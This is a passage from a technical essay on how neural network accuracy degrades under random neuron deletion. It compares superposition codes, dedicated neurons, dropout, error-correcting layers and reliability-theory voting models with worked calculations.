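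The expected squared error in an active feature's readout is the sum of the squared signal error and the interference variance. In the same example, it is 0.040 before deletion, 0.047 at p = 0.1 and 0.27 at p = 0.5. All of the initial error comes from interference, but by p = 0.5 most of it comes from lost signal. The first 10% of deletions raise the error by only about a sixth, which supports the informal argument that a network already working with interference should be little affected by slightly more error.

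The formula resembles an older one in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), which analyses networks that add up many random codewords in one layer and later retrieve them. When the stored items are the only source of noise, the older formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio equal to the square root of the number of neurons per stored item. For 50 surviving neurons and five items, this is 3.2 instead of 3.5, because the older formula counts the item being retrieved as a source of noise.

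Computer hardware offers a rough check on random codes. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (Rahimi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a device that identifies the language of a sentence. It represents each letter as a long random string of bits, combines these into a profile of the sentence and picks the language whose stored profile is most similar. The device was still 98% accurate with hardware errors in 78% of the representation. These errors were outputs stuck at 0 or 1, which is not the same as deletion, and accuracy can stay high despite a large loss of signal. Still, the result is about what one would expect if stuck bits carry no information. In that case, 22% of the match between two identical strings survives, while the match between unrelated strings of 10,000 bits, the paper's example length, is typically within about 1% of chance.

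### Why interference rises when features were orthogonal

A trained network learns its feature directions rather than drawing them at random. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) notes that earlier analyses chose every entry of a codeword independently and approximated the interference with a bell curve. It relies instead on incoherence, a limit on how much any two codewords overlap, which applies however the codewords were chosen. After neurons are deleted, though, the limit would have to hold on the surviving neurons, and a small overlap in the intact layer does not guarantee that.

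The extreme case is a spread code with exactly orthogonal features. In a layer of 100 neurons, the overlap between two such features is a sum of fifty terms of +1/100 and fifty of −1/100, which cancel. Deleting a neuron with a positive term leaves an overlap of −1/100, so two features that did not interfere before now do.

The random and orthogonal cases follow from one formula. Let g be the overlap W_i · W_j before deletion. For any code whose weights are all +1/√m or −1/√m,

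expected squared interference = (1 − p)² g² + p(1 − p)/m

The first term is the original interference, which shrinks as neurons are deleted. The second is new interference, which arises because deletion upsets the balance between positive and negative contributions. If the features are orthogonal, g is zero and only the second term remains. It rises from zero, peaks when half of the neurons are gone, and then falls because few neurons are left to carry signal or interference. In a random code, g² averages 1/m, and the two terms add up to (1 − p)/m. Deletion adds as much new interference as in the orthogonal case, but it removes more of the original interference than it adds.

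The next table gives the standard deviation of the interference from four active competitors in a layer of 100 neurons.

| Fraction deleted, p | Signal | Interference, random code | Ratio | Interference, orthogonal spread code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0 | no interference |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 4.7 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 1.7 |

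The orthogonal code is better at every point, but its ratio falls much more steeply, and by p = 0.9 its initial advantage has almost gone. Judged by this ratio, the code without superposition is the one that degrades abruptly at first, because it starts from a higher value.

A trained code in superposition could lie between the two. Elhage and colleagues observed that when a model packs its features efficiently, their dimensionalities seem to add up to the number of hidden dimensions. If 400 features shared 100 neurons equally, each would have a dimensionality of 1/4, which implies an average squared overlap of 0.0075. The random code averages 0.01, so at this density even an efficient code would have three quarters as much interference.

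As with the rotated antipodal pairs, spreading orthogonal features across neurons leaves the total error unchanged. Suppose that 100 orthogonal features share 100 neurons evenly and one feature is active at full strength. The expected squared error in its readout is p² + p(1 − p)/100, and each of the 99 other readouts picks up a false signal whose expected square is p(1 − p)/100. These add up to p, the same as for dedicated neurons. At p = 0.1, the total is 0.10, of which only 0.011 is error in the active feature. The rest comes from 99 false signals with a typical size of 0.03, which a later threshold could discard.

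### How trained codes depart from the assumptions

The calculation assumed that every feature has length 1, which is a fair approximation for the features a toy model learns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, rely on it to count the features in models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, the lengths cluster around 1 or 0 across many model sizes and degrees of superposition, and frequent features tend to be better represented.

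*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the features near 0 as sacrificed. Deletion can't damage these features, so they add a constant error to an average over all features and make the average curve flatter. If 30% of the features were sacrificed, deletion could affect only the other 70%.

A negative bias has the opposite effect. It stays fixed as neurons are deleted, so it cancels a growing share of the remaining readout. Suppose a feature's readout is 1.1 before a bias of −0.1, which gives a correct output of 1. With half the neurons deleted, the average readout is 0.55 and the output is 0.45 instead of 0.5. In an evenly spread code, the output would reach zero with about 91% of the neurons deleted.

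The interference formulas also set every active feature to full strength. In the toy model's data, an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, whose square averages 1/3. Using these values cuts the interference variance to a third and raises the initial ratio for a full-strength feature from 5.0 to 8.7. The ratio rises by the same factor at every p, so its decline keeps the same shape.

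Random signs are probably the least realistic assumption, since training arranges overlaps to suit the data. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together. The model as a whole was in superposition, but the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. If larger networks do the same, the features active on an ordinary input will mostly be orthogonal to one another. If these features are also spread over many neurons, the interference among them would start near zero and rise as neurons are deleted, even in a layer with far more features than neurons.

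Antipodal pairs differ from both cases because each neuron contributes −W_ki² to the overlap between the two members, which is never positive. Deleting any number of neurons therefore can't make one member's interference in the other's readout positive, so the output ReLU still removes it. New positive interference can come only from features outside the pair.

The amount of overlap also depends on training. Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary toy models with ones also trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary models. The researchers changed inputs rather than deleting neurons, so the comparison shows only that g² can vary between models of the same size.

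When input and output weights are separate, a neuron can contribute negatively to a feature. Negative contributions leave the mean retained signal at 1 − p but can greatly increase the scatter. For example, if two neurons contribute 2 and −1 to a feature, the contributions add up to 1 and the formula for N gives 1/5. The scatter is then five times that of a dedicated neuron, and the expected squared error at p = 0.1 is 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the dedicated neuron. With a ReLU on the hidden layer, N can also vary from one input to the next.

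### Dropout and the missing experiment

No published work appears to plot a degradation curve for a trained toy model of superposition, so the curves above come only from calculation. The experiment would be easy to run, since the models are tiny and the experimenter knows every feature. In the closest published experiments, dropout deletes neurons during training, and researchers examine the resulting code.

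*superposition and dropout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the toy-model experiment with five features and two hidden neurons. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the models never progressed from antipodal pairs to the pentagon, and the features lined up with the neurons. Performance suffered, and more training did not restore it. At a rate of 0.15, both superposition and performance fell between the levels seen with no dropout and with a rate of 0.4.

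A second post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output model*, varies the dropout rate. Without dropout, the trained directions had no preferred orientation. At low rates they tended to point away from the neuron axes, which raises N, and at rates above about 50% they aligned with the axes, which lowers N towards 1. This pattern appeared with sparse features and largely disappeared with dense ones.

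The first post tentatively explains the loss of superposition by the chance of disturbance. A feature on k neurons escapes all deletions with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, a dedicated feature escapes 90% of the time and one spread over a hundred neurons almost never does. But the spread feature keeps 0.90 of its signal, give or take 0.03, and its expected squared signal error is about a ninth of the dedicated feature's. Frequent disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because spreading a feature reduces the expected error in its own readout even though it is disturbed more often. A more likely cause is the new interference that deletion creates between spread features, and the post also mentions a disproportionate increase in interference. Neither post tests this directly.

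Dropout also reduced the number of features in somewhat larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three sparse parity tasks, in which the network must report whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. Raising the dropout rate lowered the estimated number of features by up to 50%, most sharply in the narrow networks.

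Dropout therefore affects a network's degradation curve in at least two ways. It changes N, and it fits the readout weights and biases to a layer with missing neurons. The fixed-readout formulas are probably least accurate for networks trained with heavy dropout, which are also the networks we would most expect to tolerate deletion.

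## How thresholds and redundancy change the curve

The squared-error curve measures how far a readout is from the correct value. But many networks use the readout to make a decision, such as whether a feature is present or which word comes next, and that decision can stay correct even when the readout is far off. The same code can therefore give several degradation curves, depending on how the readout is used.

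The figures below are calculations unless a named work is given as the source. Most are for the random code from the previous section, in which the layer has 100 neurons, every weight is +1/10 or −1/10, and five features are active at full strength. Each neuron is deleted independently with the same probability p. The calculations use a normal distribution (the bell curve) to approximate the exact distribution of the readout.

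### A detector with a threshold

Consider a detector that reports a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. Before ablation, an active feature has an average readout of 1. Interference from the other four gives this a standard deviation of 0.2, so the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and the detector finds 99% of active features. After ablation the average is 1 − p, and

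variance of the readout = 4(1 − p)/100 + p(1 − p)/100

The first term is interference, and the second is the scatter in the retained signal. The table gives the share of active features that the detector still finds. The table also covers dedicated neurons without interference and the code that spreads orthogonal features evenly over all 100 neurons.

| Fraction deleted, p | Dedicated neurons | Random code | Orthogonal spread code |
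|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Dedicated neurons give the straight line 1 − p, because each feature is either intact or gone. The random code does better up to p = 0.5 and worse after that. At its steepest, it loses about 2.7 percentage points for each 1% of neurons deleted.

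With dedicated neurons, features fail one at a time. In a spread code, all features weaken together and reach the threshold at about the same time, so accuracy drops suddenly even though the signal declines steadily. Without interference, deleting neurons one by one from an evenly spread code would make every feature fail at the fiftieth deletion. Interference makes this drop more gradual by pushing some readouts above the threshold and others below it, which is why the random code falls less steeply than the orthogonal one. With this readout, superposition makes a spread code's decline more gradual only by adding noise to the layer.

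The drop gets sharper in wider layers. With 1,000 neurons and still five active features, the detector finds 97% of the active features at p = 0.4 and 1% at p = 0.6.

The position of the drop depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would move the halfway point from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7, but the detector would wrongly report 9% of absent features before ablation, instead of 1.3%. If the threshold instead fell in proportion to the signal, the detector would find 95% of active features at p = 0.5 and 90% at p = 0.7, but it would also wrongly report about 6% of absent features at p = 0.5.

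Features fail at the same time only if they also have similar margins. Suppose active features have strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and ignore interference. A feature of strength 0.6 then fails at p = 0.17 and one of full strength at p = 0.5. The share still detected is 89% at p = 0.1, 57% at p = 0.3 and zero at p = 0.5. It falls from the first deletions, with no plateau, even though each feature fails abruptly.

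### What an average over features can hide

The table counts only active features. If the layer stores 400 features, the other 395 are absent, and before ablation the detector wrongly reports about five of them on a typical input. It still classifies about 98.7% of the 400 features correctly. With half the neurons deleted, it misses half of the active features but makes only about 0.3 false reports per input, because interference has shrunk. Its accuracy rises to about 99.3%, so by this measure ablation has improved the layer. With every neuron deleted, the detector reports nothing and its accuracy is about 98.75%, practically the same as before ablation.

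Averages can mislead in a similar way when a layer computes many logical operations (gates) at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), such a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which criterion a claim about superposed computation meets. This also seems reasonable for degradation curves, because their shape can differ considerably depending on whether they plot the share of active features found, the share of all features labelled correctly or the share of inputs handled without error.

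### Picking the largest signal

When every signal shrinks, a threshold fails, but a comparison between signals can still work. Suppose that exactly one of ten candidate features is active, along with four non-candidate features, and that the readout picks the candidate with the largest signal. Ablation shrinks all ten signals, so the choice depends only on the ratio of signal to interference, which falls slowly, in proportion to √(1 − p).

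In the random code, the readout picks the right candidate 99.7% of the time before ablation, 98% at p = 0.3, 93% at p = 0.5, 80% at p = 0.7 and 48% at p = 0.9. Chance accuracy is 10%. With dedicated neurons, all ten candidates read as zero once the right candidate's neuron is ablated, so the readout picks one at random. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.9p, or 55% at p = 0.5.

The same layer with the same neurons missing gives 50% under one readout and 93% under the other. The language-identifying device described earlier also picks the best match, which helps explain how it could stay accurate with faults in most of its representation.

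A language model that outputs the word with the largest logit uses this kind of readout, but its loss also depends on the size of the lead. If there are two possible answers and the right one has a logit 5 higher, its probability is 99.3%. Halving both logits reduces the lead to 2.5 and the probability to 92%, and at a tenth of their original size the probability is 62%. The right answer stays ahead throughout, so the accuracy curve would be flat while the loss on the same answers rose about seventyfold.

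### A ReLU with a negative bias

The toy model outputs a continuous value rather than a yes-or-no decision or a choice. Its ReLU passes on whatever remains of the readout after the fixed bias is applied. With a bias of −0.3 and no interference, the output for a full-strength feature falls linearly from 0.7 at p = 0 to zero at p = 0.7. As a share of its original value, the output falls about 1.4 times as steeply as the retained signal.

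This curve has no initial plateau because the bias does not restore an active feature's signal. To make the output flat at the top as well, a network needs a second nonlinearity that keeps the output constant once the readout is high enough. Two ReLUs can do this together, and theoretical work on error correction uses this arrangement.

### Redundancy and capacity

Redundancy means using more neurons than a message needs, so that the neurons left after ablation still determine the message. A code can be spread across many neurons without being redundant, because the layer may still be using all of its capacity.

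Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, work out what redundancy is worth under dropout. They consider a network that could carry an amount of information C, and in which dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each layer. Without redundancy, the network loses a fraction D of its information at the first dropout layer and the same fraction of the remainder at each later one. After L layers its capacity is

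C(1 − D)^L without error correction

C(1 − D) with error correction

The second expression doesn't depend on L because the network restores the message after each loss. At a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten layers, 35% of the capacity remains without correction and 90% with it.

In Marshall and Kirchner's scheme, superposition is not a source of robustness: dropout corrupts a code in superposition just as it corrupts one with dedicated neurons, and only a redundant code recovers. This is nearly the opposite of the informal argument. The two can be reconciled because the informal argument is about a layer with spare capacity, whereas Marshall and Kirchner consider a dense code that fills its layer.

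Their formal proof covers a single dropout layer of independent neurons. They compare dropout to an erasure channel, a communication line that either delivers a symbol intact or marks it as lost. Dropout is slightly worse, because the receiver can't distinguish a deleted neuron from one whose correct output was zero. The proof avoids this problem by using a code that never uses zero, a restriction whose effect becomes negligible if each neuron can take many values. The result for L layers also assumes that each layer can decode the message and re-encode it.

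Both expressions give capacity, which is only a limit on what the best possible code could transmit, so neither is a degradation curve, but the limit does suggest a shape. Suppose that a layer's inputs need 60% of its capacity. An ideal code could transmit them almost without error until 40% of the neurons were gone, and no code could do so beyond that point. Accuracy can therefore stay flat and then drop even if capacity falls in a straight line. Each feature added to the layer uses some of the spare capacity that would have protected the others, which shortens the plateau, and there is no plateau if the inputs already need all of the capacity.

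To test whether a network can learn to correct errors, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and estimated how much information each layer retained about the input. The information didn't decay exponentially with depth. They take this to show that networks can learn to correct errors in some settings. In a separate image autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild its input), higher dropout rates concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions, as expected from a more redundant code. They did not identify the code the network used.

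### Dropout and the number of features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout reduced a measure of superposition by up to 50% in the sparse parity experiment described earlier. The measure might have been expected to rise, because if dropout makes networks more redundant, each feature might involve more neurons.

Each input had 15 numbers: three that selected a task and 12 bits, of which the selected task used four. The researchers applied dropout to the hidden layer before its ReLU, at rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden activations. This is a second network that re-describes the activations using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and the units serve as estimates of the features. If p_i is unit i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

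F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four units with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, although there are still four units. F can therefore fall because activity has become more concentrated, even if no feature has disappeared.

The paper tentatively suggests that redundant features use up capacity, so the network prunes less essential features. The weaker effect in wider networks fits this explanation. But the networks' accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some of the lost features may be ones the networks failed to learn. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. The paper describes its findings as preliminary and recommends using the measure for comparisons, not as a literal count of features.

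The researchers also did not measure how many neurons each feature occupied, and a deletion curve depends on that number. Heavy dropout made features line up with single neurons in the small models described earlier, which is a reason for caution here. But those models had few neurons, and copying a feature may only help when there are neurons to spare.

If the redundancy explanation is right, dropout should lengthen the plateau in two ways. It would spread each feature over more neurons, which reduces the scatter in the feature's retained signal, and it would leave fewer features to interfere with one another. Because this gain would come from representing fewer features, a network that tolerates deletion especially well might be less superposed than one that does not.

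Resistance to other disturbances does not always require a network to represent fewer features. In the same paper, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The authors suggest that networks add defensive features when they have spare capacity and shed features otherwise.

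### Error correction between layers

The toy model stores features and reads them back. A deep network also has to compute new features from old ones. When both sets of features outnumber the neurons, this is called computation in superposition. Each step then receives interference from the previous step and adds more.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct networks that compute logical combinations of features, such as whether two particular features are both present. A single layer can do this with a small error. In a chain of such layers, the error could grow exponentially, so they insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

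1. It reads the strength of every feature from the incoming activations.
2. It writes each active feature, as +1 or −1, to a small random set of neurons.
3. It rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

With 10,000 neurons and four active features, the formula in the proof would give each feature about 50 neurons. The proof holds for sufficiently large networks and doesn't show that these numbers would work.

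The third step removes the errors. For values between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

round(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

It gives 0 below 1/3, 1 above 2/3 and a steep ramp in between. An error smaller than 1/3 disappears completely.

Hänni and colleagues designed this layer to remove interference, but we can also calculate its effect on a signal weakened by ablation. In an evenly spread code without interference, ablating a fraction p of the neurons leaves a signal of 1 − p at the rounding step. The output stays at exactly 1 until a third of the neurons are gone, then falls linearly to 0 at two thirds. The plateau exists because the function rounds away small losses, and the fall is steep because the function triples any further loss once the margin is exceeded.

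Depth makes the fall steeper. Suppose that every layer is missing 30% of its neurons. Without correction, the signal is 0.7 after one layer and 0.03 after ten. With rounding, it returns to 1 after each layer. If every layer is missing 40%, the signal even with rounding is 0.80 after the first layer, 0.44 after the second and 0 after the third. A deep network with this correction would therefore work perfectly with 30% of its neurons missing and fail completely with 40% missing. Interference would reduce the margin, so the collapse would happen with fewer neurons missing.

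Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reach a similar design by a different method. Each feature has its own random set of neurons, and its readout is the average over that set. When few features are active, present features read as about 1 and absent ones as close to 0, so a threshold at 1/2 recovers all of them exactly. Between computing steps, the noise on each neuron stays below 1/4. A few ReLU layers with suitable biases remove this noise by turning values below 1/2 into 0 and values near 1 into 1, so the steps can be chained without accumulating error.

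This reliability limits how many features a layer can handle. Adler and Shavit prove that, for the problems they study, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of almost orthogonal directions can be exponential in n, so it overstates how many features a network can use in computation. It also leaves out the margin that a layer must keep free to clean up its own interference, which would also absorb some deletions.

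### When the correcting neurons fail too

The calculation above assumes that the rounding function stays intact, but ablation can also remove the neurons that compute it. For a correct input of 1, the first ReLU in the formula contributes 2 and the second subtracts 1, so deleting the first changes the output from 1 to −1, and deleting the second changes it to 2. Averaging the feature's readout over 50 such functions would give some protection, since one damaged function would shift it by only 2% to 4%. But because losing either ReLU breaks a function, an experimenter who deletes individual ReLUs could find a shorter plateau than the calculation suggests.

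Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) distinguish error correction from fault tolerance in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*. Error correction uses reliable components to repair a damaged message, whereas fault tolerance has to work even when the repairing components are faulty. One fault they study is a connection that outputs zero with probability p, which closely resembles random ablation.

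The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who replaced each component with several copies and took a majority vote. If each of three copies fails 10% of the time, the majority fails 2.8% of the time. A second vote across three such groups lowers the failure rate to 0.23%. But if each copy fails 60% of the time, the failure rate rises to 65% after one vote and 72% after two. Voting helps only when the copies' failure rate is below a threshold, which is 50% if the voters never fail and much lower if they can. Zlokapa and colleagues cite a threshold of about 9% for circuits built from one common type of logic gate.

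Below such a threshold, more redundancy can make errors as rare as desired, and above it the construction stops working. Zlokapa and colleagues prove that networks of faulty neurons can have such a threshold, using a code modelled on grid cells, which help mammals track their location. They estimate that their design, with 3,000 repetitions, could withstand failure rates of about 70%. They note that their threshold is a lower bound, because a better design might tolerate more.

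Random noise that affects every neuron is harder to remove than occasional complete failures, because averaging k copies reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, while voting suppresses complete failures exponentially. The decoder therefore adds up evidence from many neurons and picks the value with the largest total, so it is another largest-signal readout.

### Do trained networks correct errors?

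These constructions show that a network could have a plateau, but so far there is only indirect evidence that training produces one. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely altered the output. They call these plateaus weak evidence of error correction.

A correction mechanism has to respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) looks for this more specific sign by measuring the selectivity with an exponent. At an exponent of 2, a network can't favour more directions than the layer has dimensions, which is too few for a layer in superposition. In a toy model, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 for directions rotated further away from them.

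Small trained networks can also learn part of the theoretical design. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises a dispute about networks with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 sparse features. One group argued that networks trained in the ordinary way, on squared error, mostly exploit a shortcut in the task instead of computing in superposition. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced a solution that assigns each feature a small set of neurons. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes this solution as similar, but not identical, to the codes Hänni and colleagues proposed. The paper leaves open whether deeper networks would learn anything like their error-correction layers.

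None of this work measures how performance changes as neurons are deleted. A plateau around small changes in activation makes a plateau in the deletion curve more likely, but deleting 30% of a layer's neurons is a large change. If each feature is spread across many neurons, the deletion also weakens every active feature at once. Ordinary interference raises some readouts and lowers others, so a mechanism tuned to correct it might have little margin against a loss that lowers them all.

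## When independent heuristics give the same curve

Independent heuristics can produce exactly the same degradation curve as features in superposition. Whether they do depends on how many heuristics support each answer, how the network combines them, and how the experimenter chooses which neurons to delete.

In this section, each heuristic has its own neuron, and the experimenter deletes each neuron independently with probability p. Most of the mathematics comes from reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates how likely a machine is to keep working as its parts fail. Its reliability function gives the chance that a machine works when each part works with probability x. Each neuron survives with probability 1 − p, so with x = 1 − p this function is a degradation curve read from right to left. The figures are calculations unless a source is named.

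### Three ensembles of heuristics

In the simplest ensemble, each input depends on one rule and no other rule can replace it. The network gets the input right if that rule's neuron survives, so the expected accuracy is 1 − p. This holds however many rules there are and however unevenly the inputs fall among them. Unevenness only affects how much accuracy varies from one random choice of neurons to the next. If rule k handles a share u_k of the inputs, and z_k is 1 if its neuron survives and 0 if it does not, the accuracy after one particular set of deletions is

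z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + … + z_m u_m

This is also the formula for the retained signal of a single feature with shares u_k. Plots of accuracy for exclusive rules and of retained signal for a spread feature would therefore show the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, even though the two arrangements are opposites.

A second possibility is that several rules cover each input and any one of them is enough. If c rules cover an input, the network fails on it only when all c neurons are deleted, so accuracy is 1 − p^c. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives the reliability of two components in parallel as x_1 + x_2 − x_1 x_2, which becomes 1 − p² when each survives with probability 1 − p. With five rules per input, accuracy is still 97% after half of the neurons are deleted, and 41 percentage points of the loss come in the last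 tenth of the deletions.

If some inputs have more backup rules than others, the overall curve is an average of such curves. Each is either straight or gets steeper as p rises, so no average of them can fall steeply at first and then level off. That shape appears when a rule needs several neurons at once. If it needs all c of them, it works with probability (1 − p)^c, which for c = 5 is 59% at p = 0.1 and 17% at p = 0.3.

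In the third ensemble, N rules each add an equal vote for the right answer, and the network is correct if at least a fraction t of the votes survives. Let k be the smallest whole number of votes that reaches this fraction. The accuracy is then a binomial tail, the chance that at least k of N neurons survive:

accuracy = Σ_{j=k}^{N} C(N, j) (1 − p)^j p^(N−j)

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose the j survivors. Engineers call this model a k-out-of-n system. It includes the earlier cases, since k = 1 gives 1 − p^N, k = N gives (1 − p)^N, and a single vote gives 1 − p.

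| Fraction deleted, p | One exclusive rule | Any one of 5 | At least 3 of 5 votes | At least 13 of 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 99.8% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 83.2% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

### A spread feature behaves like a vote

Take a feature with equal shares on N neurons, and suppose that it is the only active feature, at full strength. Its readout after deletion is then just its retained signal,

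R = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N) / N

The number of survivors follows a Binomial(N, 1 − p) distribution, and R is that number divided by N. Now take N heuristics that each add a vote of 1/N to the right answer. The surviving vote is

V = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N) / N

R and V are the same random quantity, so any performance measure that depends only on this quantity has the same average in both networks at every p. Both networks give the binomial tail above with a threshold, and p² + p(1 − p)/N with squared error.

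As a numerical example, suppose one network spreads a feature over five neurons with weights of +1/√5 or −1/√5, and a detector reports the feature when the readout exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three of the five neurons. In the other network, five heuristics each raise the right answer's logit by 1, and other parts of the network give the strongest wrong answer a fixed logit of 2.5, so the right answer wins if at least three heuristics survive. At p = 0.3, all five survive in 16.8% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and exactly three in 30.9%, so both networks are correct 83.7% of the time. They also agree at every other p, because the same sets of deletions cause both to fail.

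One could describe the five neurons of the spread feature as five copies of the rule "if the feature is present, add one fifth". In this special case, the two mechanisms are arguably the same computation described in two ways.

The curves no longer match if the heuristics are exclusive, meaning that each handles a different kind of input. With 30% of its neurons deleted, a detector for a feature spread over 25 neurons still finds the feature 98.3% of the time, while a set of 25 exclusive rules with 30% deleted answers 70% of inputs correctly. With 70% deleted, the figures are 1.7% and 30%. The curves meet only when none, half or all of the neurons or rules are deleted.

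Even curves this different can have the same or nearly the same average accuracy. Averaged over p from 0 to 1, accuracy is exactly one half in both networks. Sager and colleagues summarise their curves by the average accuracy between p = 0 and p = 0.8. On that measure the exclusive rules, whose curve is a straight line, would score 0.60, and the spread feature, whose curve has a long plateau and a steep drop, would score 0.625.

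### Interference as erroneous votes

Interference changes each neuron's contribution, but the argument still holds. In the random code used earlier, with 100 neurons and five active features, a neuron contributes 0.01 to the readout of the feature of interest, plus or minus 0.01 for each of the other four. Its net contribution is −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. On a typical input, nearly a third of the neurons therefore lower the readout instead of raising it.

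Heuristics can reproduce this if each rule votes for a wrong answer as well as the right one. This is plausible because the subtraction rule described earlier, which promotes answers between 150 and 180, raises the logits of both 158 and 159, so it doesn't separate them. Another rule might favour the wrong answer on a particular input. A rule's net vote is its support for the right answer minus its support for the competing answer. If 100 rules have net votes with the same distribution as the neurons' contributions, and the network is correct when the total exceeds 0.5, accuracy follows the threshold curve already calculated for the random code.

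The correct vote and the erroneous vote must come from the same neuron, so that deleting that neuron removes both. If they came from separate neurons, the total would have the same mean and variance but a slightly different distribution.

### What the curve depends on

The matches above are instances of a general result. Let c_k(x) be neuron k's contribution on input x, and suppose that whether the network is correct depends only on the sum of the surviving contributions and the right answer. Then the random-deletion curve depends only on the joint distribution of the contributions and the right answer over inputs.

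To prove this, go through every possible set S of surviving neurons. Let A_S be the accuracy over all inputs when exactly the neurons in S survive, and let |S| be their number. The curve is

A(p) = Σ_S (1 − p)^|S| p^(m−|S|) A_S

A_S is the fraction of inputs on which the contributions from S add up to a correct output, and we can compute it from the joint distribution alone. The factor in front of A_S is the chance that the deletions leave exactly S. The formula doesn't depend on what a neuron represents, so the result is the same whether we call a contribution a heuristic's vote or a share of a feature. The same proof works for squared error or any other score that depends on the sum.

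Matching the neurons one at a time is not enough to give the same curve, because the joint distribution also matters. Suppose that each of the 100 rules keeps the distribution of net votes given above, but they all err together, so that they all have the same net vote on any one input. The total before deletion is then −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, and the network is correct on 11 of 16 inputs, or 69%. Accuracy is still 69% at p = 0.3 and falls to 31% at p = 0.7. With independent errors, accuracy is 99% before deletion, 88% at p = 0.3 and 5% at p = 0.7. Whether the errors of real heuristics are independent is an empirical question, and rules that respond to similar patterns could well err on the same inputs.

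Two networks with different joint distributions can still share a curve, because random deletion averages over all sets of the same size. Let φ_j be the average of A_S over all sets of j survivors. Then

A(p) = Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(m, j) (1 − p)^j p^(m−j) φ_j

Marichal and Mathonet prove this form for machines that either work or fail. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of surviving neurons, and the curve contains only 101 averages over those sets.

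They also give a pair of different eight-part systems with identical curves. The first works if parts 1 and 2 work, or parts 2, 3 and 4, or parts 5, 6, 7 and 8. The second works if parts 1 and 3 work, or parts 2, 4 and 5, or parts 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Both have the reliability function

x² + x³ − x⁶ − x⁷ + x⁸

In each system, exactly four pairs of parts are fatal when both members are missing. In the first, all four pairs contain part 2. In the second, three contain part 1 and the fourth consists of parts 2 and 3. Random deletion removes a fatal pair equally often in both systems, so you can't tell from the curve which parts are critical.

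### Mixtures of votes can fit almost anything

Rearranging the sum over φ_j expresses the curve in terms of voting ensembles:

A(p) = φ_0 + Σ_{k=1}^{m} (φ_k − φ_{k−1}) × P(at least k of m neurons survive)

φ_0 is the accuracy with no neurons left. Each probability in the sum is the curve of a vote that needs k of m neurons, and φ_k − φ_{k−1} is its weight. If average accuracy never falls as more neurons survive, no weight is negative. Every such network therefore has exactly the curve of a population of inputs decided by votes with different thresholds, whatever its real mechanism is.

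In reliability theory the weights are called the signature of a system, an idea Samaniego introduced in 1985. The k-th entry of the signature is the probability that the k-th failure stops the system. One of Marichal and Mathonet's examples is a bridge, an arrangement of five links in which two routes run side by side and the fifth link connects them in the middle. It stops at the second failure with probability 1/5, at the third with probability 3/5 and at the fourth with probability 1/5. So although the bridge is not a voting system, its curve is one fifth of a four-out-of-five vote, three fifths of a three-out-of-five vote and one fifth of a two-out-of-five vote.

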